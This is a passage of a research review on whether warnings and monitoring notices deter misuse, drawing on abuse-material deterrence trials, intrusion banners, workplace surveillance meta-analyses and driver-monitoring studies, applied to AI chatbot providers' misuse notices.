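The researchers counted how many then tried to enter. They later repeated the design with a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*). *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with messages that offered help. The figures marked "about" in the table come from the reported odds ratios.

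| Trial | Message | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 73% |
| | Police may trace users | About 51% |
| | The material may be illegal | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 60% |
| | Sharing images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 43% |
| | The same text with an animated arrest | 38% |
| 2024 | None | About 73% |
| | Deterrent message with an image | 35% |
| | Offer of help | About 40% |
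| | Offer of help with an image | 47% |

In the first trial, messages about harm to viewers or to the women shown had smaller effects, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. Harm messages did best on Ahmia, but that study measured whether people sought help, while Prichard and colleagues measured whether they turned back. A message may prompt people to seek help without making them turn back, or the reverse.

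The plain offer of help worked almost as well as the deterrent message, and with about 120 men in each group, chance could easily have produced the five-point gap between them. A provider therefore may not need a punitive notice to turn people away, at least when they are only curious.

These effects look much larger than Google's 3.8 points, but the men in the control groups saw no warning, whereas Google replaced one warning with another. The men had also come across the pornography through an advertisement on a fitness site, so they were probably less determined than people who search for abuse material.

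The warnings may also have worked partly because they interrupted people. Every message in the first trial covered the screen and began by telling the men that the women might look younger than they were, which could have put some of the men off by itself. Researchers can separate the effect of the interruption from that of the content by showing one group a neutral banner. NSCR's *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch crime research institute, gives "the site is loading" as an example. The harm messages interrupted people just as much but had weaker results, which suggests that the content did matter.

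### A warning and a scripted chatbot on Pornhub

Since February 2021, Pornhub has shown a warning to users in the United Kingdom who search for a banned term. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot that uses prewritten answers to direct people to an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 82% of the sessions with a warning included only one warning.

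Some of the 82% of people who made only one such search would have stopped there without the warning. If that was true of 75% of sessions, the warning accounts for at most seven percentage points. The researchers couldn't tell because they had no data from before the warning began. The *reThink chatbot evaluation* from the Internet Watch Foundation, which developed the chatbot, states that the warning and chatbot reduced the total number of searches for abuse material, but this evidence doesn't establish that.

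The evidence for the chatbot itself is somewhat better, because Pornhub switched it off for a month. In July 2021, when users saw only the warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, with the chatbot off. This pattern is consistent with the chatbot helping. But Pornhub had also reworded the warning twice that spring, and a comparison of three Julys can't rule out other causes.

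Users seldom followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website, or about one for every 5,700 appearances. Its effect also weakened, most clearly after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues think many people had already seen it and suggest changing the message from time to time. Some participants in *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, a study of an app that blocks abuse material, also wanted to be able to change the app's message so that they wouldn't become "numb" to it.

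A warning can also frighten people who may have done nothing wrong. Some of Pornhub's banned terms were ambiguous, and one user repeatedly told the chatbot that he hadn't searched for anything illegal. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats that the project had probably prompted. Several callers panicked after a single warning because they feared they were on a watch list or would go to jail. The researchers couldn't check whether these people were innocent, but the warning had evidently left them unsure what would happen next. A nurse who sees an unexplained notice about poisons could be just as frightened.

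### Surveillance banners for computer intruders

People who break into computers are a harder test of warnings, because they have already shown they are willing to commit an offence. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects*, set up decoy computers at an American university and recorded what intruders did after getting in. Some displayed a banner warning of monitoring, legal penalties and possible referral to the police.

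In two experiments, with 1,058 and 3,768 intrusions, the banner shortened intrusions but did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. It shortened repeated intrusions less when the computer had a fast connection, perhaps because intruders would risk more for a more useful computer.

A later experiment at an American university used a much simpler banner: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." According to START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, intruders came back to each of the 660 computers about 4.5 times, with or without the banner. But in intrusions that lasted more than 50 seconds, the banner made them 8% less likely to enter any commands, which they would have to do to steal or damage anything.

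CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime-prevention research, rates these banners "Ineffective" and the warnings by Prichard and colleagues "Effective". The two ratings are based on different standards of success. Prichard and colleagues counted a man as deterred if he didn't click on one button, whereas intruders counted as deterred only if they left immediately or stayed away afterwards. The pornography warnings might have seemed much less effective if researchers had measured whether the men stayed away from such sites for the next month.

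The intruders may have shown what criminologists call "restrictive deterrence." A person who isn't frightened enough to give up may still offend less often, or more carefully, to reduce the risk of punishment. A shorter intrusion could mean less damage, which an AI provider would consider a partial success, but it could also mean that the intruder had become better at avoiding attention, which would be evasion.

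Two studies looked for signs of this caution in the same experiment at a Chinese university, where decoy computers showed intruders a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. *The restrictive deterrent effect of warning messages* (Jones, 2014) found that the moral appeal generally reduced intruders' activity on the computer. The threats seem to have had the opposite effect. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports that intruders who saw either threat entered more commands.

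Howell and colleagues then examined whether intruders who saw a threat were quicker to check the system for signs of observation. They found one significant difference in 36 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about two. This gives no evidence that the threats made intruders more careful, and only weak evidence that they didn't. Some intruders may not have understood the message, and the most cautious may have left without entering a command, which would have removed them from the analysis.

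### Threats to people who believe they are anonymous

Warning users that they could be traced worked well in the Australian trial. The men were on the ordinary web, where police can often find a user through an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This made the warning both true and easy to believe.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that the same threat would be less credible on Tor, where tracing a user through an IP address isn't feasible. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research that hackers don't expect the police to catch them, which may be one reason the banners didn't drive them away.

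A warning can mention the law even when the user is anonymous. Ahmia's legal messages warned of the risk of arrest without claiming that anyone was tracing the reader, and they led to more clicks on help than the neutral text did. Information about harm or confidential help also remains believable when the provider does not know who is reading.

An employee using an AI service on a work account knows that her employer can identify her, but a person using a free account under an invented name may doubt that a warning about the police applies to him. He may find a threat to close the account more believable, even if it wouldn't worry him much.

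### Where did the people who stopped go?

Each of these studies measured what researchers could see on one service, and those measures can improve even if the harm the warning was meant to prevent does not fall.

| Study | What the researchers counted as improvement | What they could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | No further flagged search in the session | A search the next day, or on another search engine |
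| Ahmia | A click on a help link | A person who read the page and went back to searching |
| Fake websites | A decision not to enter | A visit to a similar site minutes later |
| Pornhub | Only one warning in the session | A person who had planned only one search, or who left for another site |
| Computer intruders | A shorter intrusion | A quicker or more careful intruder, or an attack on another computer |

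The most serious gap in the evidence is displacement. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that Google's logs do not show whether a person who leaves after seeing the message gave up or opened Tor instead. If half of the 3.8-point reduction came from people who moved elsewhere, the real reduction would be 1.9 points, but nobody knows the true proportion.

A warning can succeed even when the user moves on to something else. Many Pornhub users stayed on the site after a warning and watched lawful videos instead. A chatbot provider would also welcome it if a user dropped a request for a working attack and asked how to protect her own network.

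Restrictions on lawful pornography can produce mixed responses. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses*, some participants watched less after the United Kingdom introduced age checks because the process was too much trouble. Others got round the checks or used foreign sites. The participants were adults seeking lawful material, so the study can't show what proportion of offenders would respond in each way.

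The Google study followed people only to the end of a session, so it also couldn't measure how long the effect lasted. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* reports a randomised trial on a live platform in which warnings reduced risky behaviour and violations among women for up to 12 weeks but had no effect on men. That platform sent warnings to people it had scored as high-risk, rather than in response to a prohibited request.

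Interviews with offenders can cover more than one company's logs, but they have the opposite bias. Most of the people interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one ignored it, including one who remembered the message and said, "I carried on." Everyone interviewed had gone on to offend, so the study couldn't include anyone whom a warning had stopped.

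### Would the results carry over to an AI chatbot?

Ó Ciardha and colleagues name only two earlier large-scale evaluations of warnings about abuse material, one on Google Search and one on Pornhub. Neither tested a warning in a general-purpose AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The reThink chatbot on Pornhub gave scripted replies to people after they had searched the site for something forbidden.

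The results probably carry over best to requests that have almost no legitimate purpose. If a user asks a chatbot for sexual images of a child and repeats the request after a warning, there is little doubt about the user's intent. A short message about the law with an offer of confidential help seems reasonable in such cases, and the evidence suggests that it would stop some people.

Requests about biology or cybersecurity are harder to interpret. A security researcher who sees a warning may rewrite her question to explain that the network is her own. In the logs, this rewrite could look like a misuser trying different wording. If the warning frightens her into giving up, this chilling effect would count as a success under the measure Google used.

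A chatbot provider could run a better study than Google did, because many of its users are logged in. When it rewrites a notice, as OpenAI did for some cybersecurity requests, it could randomly assign each user the old or new version and follow the accounts for several weeks. Reviewers who didn't know which notice each user had seen could judge a sample of the later conversations, including those of people who had stopped asking about the subject. The study still wouldn't show who had moved to another company's model.

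## What does workplace monitoring show about notice and stated purpose?

Google can see from its logs that someone stopped searching after a warning, but not what they thought of it. Workplace researchers can ask people directly, and have compared monitored and unmonitored employees since the 1980s. Employees think better of monitoring when their employer is open about it. They also object less when its purpose is to help them improve, although that purpose changes the possible consequences for them as well as how the monitoring is described. It is much less clear whether monitoring improves behavior, because some studies found less theft and cheating while others found more rule-breaking.

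### Small effects on average

Electronic monitoring of employees includes recorded calls, cameras, location trackers and software that logs typing. Two teams have combined many studies of it in meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a draft with preliminary figures, covered 73 samples with 17,512 people and reported a small gain in task performance. The version published in 2022 covered more samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, mostly from call centres and laboratories.

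The table gives their results as correlations. Zero means monitoring made no difference to the outcome, and a positive number means monitored employees had more of it.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (draft) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, could be chance | −0.10 |
| Overall performance | 0.05, could be chance | −0.01, could be chance |
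| Rule-breaking at work | No separate figure | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that roughly 54.5% of the monitored employees break rules more often than the median employee, compared with 45.5% of the others.

Even a small increase in rule-breaking is a bad result for an employer who installed monitoring to prevent it. But the figure comes from only 11 samples and relies on what employees admitted or what their coworkers reported. All but one of the studies took place outside a laboratory, where employers may have monitored more closely because their staff were already breaking rules.

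The results also varied widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than their average of 0.09. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in more than a quarter of settings. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular workplace, let alone on a chatbot.

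### What openness changed

Ravid and colleagues also compared more and less transparent monitoring. Employees who knew more about the monitoring had better attitudes overall, with a correlation of 0.24 across 13 samples. The correlations with job satisfaction (0.38) and feeling supported by the employer (0.37) were stronger but came from fewer samples.

Openness did much less to reduce employees' sense that monitoring invaded their privacy. The correlation was −0.08, which could be due to chance. An employee who learns that software reads her email may respect her employer for telling her and still dislike the monitoring.

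The draft estimates that the link between openness and attitudes falls between −0.06 and 0.55 in about 80% of settings, so openness probably makes no difference in some workplaces.

The draft has no result on whether openness affects rule-breaking. Only two samples tested its effect on task performance, and only two tested its effect on stress, too few to estimate either effect. An AI provider can therefore take the draft as evidence that a fuller notice may improve acceptance, but not that it will reduce misuse.

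Workers who had some control over how and when they were monitored tended to have better attitudes, and the link was about as strong as it was for openness. Business customers of AI companies gained a form of control when they began storing their own records. Providers can't give the public much control over monitoring, because someone planning misuse would turn it off.

Extra information can also be unwelcome. In the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring that gave employees feedback was associated with more stress (0.27) than monitoring without feedback (−0.02). They suggest the feedback may not have been useful, for instance if it only told people how much work they had already done. A chatbot user who is repeatedly told that her request was flagged, but not why, might also feel stressed.

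The research setting may explain much of that difference, however. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces, where monitoring was generally more stressful.

### Does a good reason help?

Ravid and colleagues sorted the studies by what people were told the monitoring was for. Only the first and third correlations below clearly differ from zero.

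| Stated purpose | Correlation with attitudes | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging performance, preventing losses or raising profit | −0.20 | 9 |
| Helping employees develop | 0.20 | 3 |
| Administration or safety | 0.05 | 3 |
| No reason given | −0.27 | 3 |

Employees seem to accept monitoring for safety more readily than monitoring used to judge their performance. But this comparison is between different studies, and the safety studies may have involved different jobs and less intrusive equipment. Stress was about as high when the purpose was safety as when it was performance.

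Misuse monitoring falls into more than one category. An AI company has a safety purpose when it looks for someone planning an attack, and a purpose closer to loss prevention when it looks for stolen accounts or people copying its model. A notice that mentions only safety puts the whole system in the more popular category, but a user who can lose her account has good reason to think the company is also using the system to judge her.

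Siegel and colleagues found no strong evidence that the purpose given for monitoring affected job satisfaction or stress. Job satisfaction suffered more when employees received no explanation than when they were told the monitoring was about performance, while stress was worse when they were told it was about performance. These estimates were all imprecise, and too few studies had used a developmental purpose to test its effect on either outcome.

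A good reason may also fail to make up for heavy monitoring. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research by Holt, Lang and Sutton (2017) in which people thought a potential employer less ethical when it monitored its staff heavily, even when they were given the most common justifications.

### Software or a human supervisor

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of monitoring's purpose from the effects of the job and the equipment. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four studies comparing monitoring by software with monitoring by a person. The fourth also varied the purpose of the monitoring.

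In the first, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy under AI (2.81 out of 7, compared with 3.32 under a person) and a stronger wish to resist (3.54, compared with 2.93). These were memories of different events, so the differences may have arisen because the AI systems were stricter.

To deal with that problem, the second study had groups of students meet on Zoom to invent themes for an amusement park. Some groups believed that a research assistant was monitoring them, and others saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was really an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for their park.

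Of the 157 students, 30.9% of those in the AI groups later criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the others. Students in the AI groups also came up with fewer attractions, averaging 6.07 compared with 8.37. But the AI account stayed in the meeting throughout, while the assistant left and came back to deliver the message aloud.

In the third study, with 117 participants, the researchers kept both observers in the meeting and sent both messages in writing. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. In the AI groups, 11.7% of participants criticised the monitoring, compared with nobody in the other groups. Participants in the AI groups also produced fewer attractions on average (6.18 compared with 7.74) and felt less autonomy, which seemed to explain the criticism but not the lower output. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may have found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating.

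In the fourth study, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. Half read that the purpose was to evaluate their performance, and half that it was to give them feedback for their development.

| Monitor and purpose | Perceived autonomy (1 to 7) | Intention to quit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, evaluation | 2.49 | 5.20 |
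| Person, evaluation | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm, development | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, development | 3.03 | 4.55 |

Purpose mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did the monitoring. When an algorithm did it, changing the purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. Replacing the algorithm with a person while keeping the evaluation lowered it by only 0.28 points, which could be due to chance. People felt clearly less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person when the purpose was evaluation, but not when it was development.

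The experiment changed more than the framing, so it does not show that an AI company should describe its misuse monitoring as help for users. People who read that software will evaluate them can expect it to affect their jobs, while people who read that it will give them feedback can ignore the advice. A provider's misuse classifier can still get a user banned, even if the notice describes it as help.

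Schlund and Zitek recognise this limit. They write that facial recognition for detecting unethical behaviour would be hard to present as developmental, and they warn of a backlash if an employer promises development and then uses the data for evaluation. A provider could come closer to a developmental purpose by changing what it does, for example by explaining the rule after a first minor violation without imposing a penalty. It could then truthfully say that the notice was meant to help.

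### Two different fears

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by humans. They worried less that someone would think badly of them when only technology tracked them.

The two sets of results are consistent if people prefer software when they fear that a person will see something embarrassing, but prefer a person when they fear that software will misinterpret them and they will suffer for it. Schlund and Zitek point out that the earlier experiments involved more developmental settings, where a mistake by the software had minor consequences for people.

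Misuse monitoring can make users fear both that a person will read their chats and that software will judge them without human review. A user who has told a chatbot about her divorce may be relieved that only software reads most chats. If the software then closes her account over a misunderstood question about sleeping pills, she will want a person to look at it. A provider can address the first fear by telling users "No human reads your conversations unless they are flagged" and the second by promising that a person will hear her appeal.

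Later research on decisions about jobs suggests that the second fear is common. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and trust. The size of the effect depended partly on how much of the decision the algorithm made.

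Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* that workers' responses to monitoring depend heavily on whether the system judges their behaviour out of context. They surveyed 435 people in Europe who do small paid tasks online, in three waves. OpenAI promises that reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation, which would address that problem, at least for users whose cases reach a reviewer.

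### Why monitoring might increase cheating

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) investigated why monitoring might lead people to break more rules, which dislike of monitoring doesn't explain by itself. They first surveyed about 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment.

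A survey can't show whether monitoring or misconduct came first, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would be monitored electronically during a series of tasks, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The employees who had been told they would be monitored cheated more.

The researchers' explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. Monitored employees were more likely to hold whoever oversaw the surveillance responsible for the employees' own behaviour. *Stripped of agency* (2023), the academic paper on this research, links the effect to moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their usual moral standards to their actions.

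Similarly, a chatbot user who knows that software checks every request might assume that anything it lets through is acceptable, and stop asking herself whether she should be doing it. The workplace experiment doesn't show that AI users think this way, but it gives providers a reason to say that their classifiers don't catch all misuse.

Fair treatment weakened the effect, because employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. According to Advisory Board (2022), the researchers advise employers to explain what data they collect and to present monitoring as a tool for "empowering — not punishing" employees. A notice can easily explain what data is collected, but whether monitoring seems empowering also depends on what the employer does with the data, and friendly wording won't help much if the appeals process is useless.

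### Where monitoring did reduce misconduct

Two studies of real workplaces had more encouraging results. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect staff theft. Theft fell by about 22% and revenue rose by about 7%, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than being replaced.

The other study changed only how much of the monitoring employees could see. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a telemarketing company that checked the successes its callers claimed. Managers told callers about fewer of their bad calls than the company had found, so the checking seemed lighter than it was. Cheating increased, as the deterrence model in the earlier section on speed checks predicts it will when people think they are less likely to be caught.

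But a substantial number of callers didn't cheat more. The researchers collected 156 survey responses from callers to statements such as "The company cares about me", and found that the difference was related to how well callers thought their employer treated them. This fits the finding by Thiel and colleagues about fairness. The callers who felt well treated apparently had a reason to be honest that didn't depend on being watched.

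These results don't necessarily contradict the increase in rule-breaking in the meta-analysis, because the studies counted different things. The restaurant study measured theft that the new software could identify. Surveys of rule-breaking also include lateness, wasted time and rudeness to colleagues. In an interview with Brink News, Thiel described rule-breaking that ranged from sabotage and theft to "sloughing off". A waiter could stop stealing because of the software but start arriving late because he resents it.

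Monitoring can improve the work it measures without improving the job as a whole. In the call-centre research in *The Invisible Eye?*, call quality was better when assessments were more frequent. Siegel and colleagues cite evidence that employees concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest, which might explain why they found no overall gain.

Whether monitoring reduces misconduct overall also depends on how common misconduct was beforehand. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 employees steal, and monitoring stops 22% of them, or 11 people. If resentment leads 2% of the other 950 to start breaking some rule, that adds 19 rule-breakers, and misconduct becomes more common. If 300 employees had been stealing, the same rates would mean 66 people stopping and 14 starting, so misconduct would become less common.

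A chatbot's users are much more like the first workforce, since very few of them intend misuse. An honest employee who feels distrusted can retaliate by working slowly, but an honest chatbot user who feels distrusted is more likely to complain, leave or ask fewer questions than to start misusing the chatbot.

The stakes also differed, since restaurant staff and telemarketers risked their jobs while participants in short experiments risked very little. If a provider's only penalty is closing a free account, its users are in some ways closer to those participants than to the employees.

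### How employees get round monitoring

Some employees respond to monitoring by faking the activity it measures. In 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. The case shows that evasion happens even when employees can lose their jobs for it, but not how common it is, since nobody can count the people who weren't caught.

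Measuring something like keyboard activity encourages this, because typing is only a rough sign of the work the bank wanted, and an employee who is reading a contract may look idle. A misuse classifier uses a more direct measure, the request itself, but its score is still only an estimate of what the user intends.

Other employees move the forbidden activity elsewhere. Siegel and colleagues explain that monitoring office computers became less useful against personal web browsing once employees had smartphones. An employer who looked only at the company network could easily think the monitoring had worked.

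Resistance can also be harder to identify than either of these. In *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (Cowboy State Daily, 2022), Johnathan Williams, a manager at a Wyoming branch of Love's who is himself monitored, said that heavy-handed monitoring provokes passive-aggressive behaviour that managers struggle to catch. He also said that monitoring can help employees by proving they were at work if the time clock fails to record their arrival.

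Surveys of resistance often combine several reactions. In their first study, Schlund and Zitek asked whether people wanted to criticise the monitoring, "game" it, avoid it or find an organisation that didn't use it, then averaged the four answers into one score. An AI provider would need to count complaints, evasion and departures separately.

Innocent people change their behaviour as well. Schlund and Zitek quote a student whose exams were monitored by software that looked for suspicious movements: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". She was hiding normal behaviour that the software might mistake for cheating. A nurse who removes every mention of death from a question about overdoses is doing the same thing.

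### Employees and AI users

An employee who dislikes being monitored usually can't leave at once, so her unhappiness appears in the next staff survey. A chatbot user can switch to another service in a minute. If the unhappiest users leave after a new notice, a survey of those who remain will overstate how well users accepted the notice, so a provider would need to count departures as well.

Employers also monitor mainly to see how much work people do and how well they do it, whereas an AI provider looking for misuse isn't judging the quality of a user's essay. Much of the stress in the workplace studies probably comes from constant assessment, so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to feel it. A security researcher whose work triggers flags every day is in a position more like the employee's.

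Short experiments may miss that kind of strain. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces, but none in laboratories, where participants typically face no lasting consequences. A provider that shows volunteers a notice once and asks how they feel could therefore underestimate how the notice affects people who depend on the service.

The comparison is closest for people who use AI on a work account, because they are monitored employees too. The workplace findings on fairness and openness apply almost directly to them, but both the employer and the AI company have to be fair and open.

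## How has driver monitoring been presented, and do drivers accept or defeat it?

Many drivers are now monitored too. When a car steers itself along a motorway, the driver must still watch the road. Software checks that she does, warns her if she doesn't, and may turn off the automated steering if she ignores the warnings. This is closer to misuse monitoring than counting keystrokes is, because the software checks for one forbidden behaviour and responds within seconds.

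Most drivers tell researchers they would be comfortable with driver monitoring, but some of them still break the rules. In a month-long study, new users received fewer serious warnings over time but many more minor ones. Carmakers describe the monitoring as a gentle reminder, a guardrail or a condition of use. No published trial appears to have tested whether these descriptions affect evasion.

### From a reminder to a lockout

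Partial automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver remains responsible. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) explains that no car can detect what a driver is thinking, so it must infer attention from behaviour. Some cars use steering-wheel sensors that detect turning force or touch, and others use a camera that follows the driver's head or eyes.

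GMC's *What Is Super Cruise?* describes how General Motors' hands-free system responds when a driver seems inattentive. First, a light on the steering wheel flashes green. If she doesn't respond, it flashes red, and the car beeps or the seat vibrates. A voice prompt follows, then the car slows to a stop and an adviser calls to check on her. A driver who doesn't take over when told to can't use the system again until she switches the ignition off and on.

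A system that only warns the driver has no lasting consequences for her, while one that records her can produce evidence for an insurer, an employer or a court. Carmakers' descriptions can blur this difference. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) states that no images from the camera in its BlueCruise system leave the car for Ford "during regular use". But according to a 2022 manual for a Lincoln, one of Ford's brands, reproduced in Manuals.online's *Event Data* (2021), the system may record the driver's attentiveness and photograph the driver's seat area in a crash or near-crash. Ford may have changed this since, but a driver who read only the newer article wouldn't know to ask about recording in a crash.

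### How GM, Ford and Tesla describe the monitoring

GM uses a different tone for different products. Its *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024) describes the alerts from Driver Attention Assist, which also works when the driver is steering, as "gentle reminders". GMC lets drivers adjust some of those alerts in the settings. For Super Cruise, GM makes attention a condition of driving hands-free, a condition it also states in the name of its education campaign, *Hands-Free, Eyes On*.

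GMC also warns drivers that Super Cruise can't determine whether they are awake, asleep or impaired. This disclosure is useful because drivers who think the car will detect every lapse may stop watching for lapses themselves.

Ford calls its monitoring a "non-negotiable safety guardrail" and says that the camera works even when drivers wear sunglasses. On its help page, however, Ford says that sunglasses, masks or headgear can trigger a "watch the road" warning when the driver is already watching it, and that the driver may need to take them off. The help page is more useful to a driver who gets a false warning, because it gives the probable cause and a remedy.

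Tesla explains its monitoring mostly in manuals and release notes. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla says that the cabin camera monitors attentiveness and that the driver will see escalating warnings. In *Cabin Camera*, it promises that images stay in the car by default. If the owner agrees to share data, the car can send short clips to Tesla after a collision or similar event. Tesla adds that the car may share data to diagnose a camera fault.

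Tesla's wording on penalties is much stricter. According to the 2024 release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, Tesla suspends the feature after five "strikeouts", for "maximum safety and accountability". The penalty applies even if another driver of the car earned the strikeouts, which puts the owner in much the same position as a business whose AI account is restricted because of one employee.

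### What a name made drivers believe

The clearest experiment on wording in cars tested system names. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, and said which behaviours would be safe while using each system. The names were Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. The drivers weren't told the brands or anything else about the systems, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*.

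When the system was called Autopilot, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Autoblog (2019) reports that 6% thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on. Only 27% thought they could take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise, which is designed for hands-free driving. A name can therefore make people too cautious as well as too confident.

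Because the names were chosen at random, this is good evidence that a word or two can change what people believe. It doesn't show how they would act on the road, and few participants had driven a car with such a system. An owner who has used Autopilot for a month has better evidence of what it does than its name. But a chatbot user may never see the monitoring act, so the wording of a notice could influence her for longer.

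Regulators have also objected to Tesla's product names. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla is still challenging the ruling in court, arguing that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

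Customers have had less success so far. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together over its claims about self-driving hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They didn't decide whether the claims were false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider. The effect of a published notice is hard to measure for the same reason, since many of the people it covers will never have read it.

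The same month, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while keeping the old name in the United States. The version Dutch regulators approved in April was also more restrictive than the American one, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), so any difference in behaviour between European and American drivers could come from the software rather than the name.

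### What new drivers learned in a month

Mueller and colleagues observed how people behave after they have had the warnings for a while. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation, trained them for 90 minutes, and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. At the time, the system measured attention by the force on the steering wheel and didn't use the cabin camera.

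About 98% of the alerts ended at the first stage, a silent message with a flashing light. Most of the rest escalated to a sound, and in 16 cases the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

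Escalated alerts fell by 64%, but around the first-stage alerts, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things in week 4 than in week 1. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the alert sequence and found "windows of opportunity" within it. If Tesla had looked only at escalated alerts, it might have concluded that drivers were paying more attention.

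The change looks even larger in the last row of the table. In the first week, most alerts went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla required, but hadn't moved it enough for the sensor to detect it. These alerts were roughly false positives, although a driver with a hand on the wheel may still be reading her phone. By the fourth week, alerts that began with both hands off the wheel had risen, by a rough calculation, from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. Drivers were breaking the rule more, so a larger share of the alerts were correct.

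Lockouts became rarer, and Mueller and colleagues consider them an effective deterrent. The evidence is thin, because one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and there was no comparison group without them. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds after a lockout. They may not have seen or understood the message that it was unavailable. A banned chatbot user who gets only a short notice could be just as confused about what has happened and how long the ban will last.

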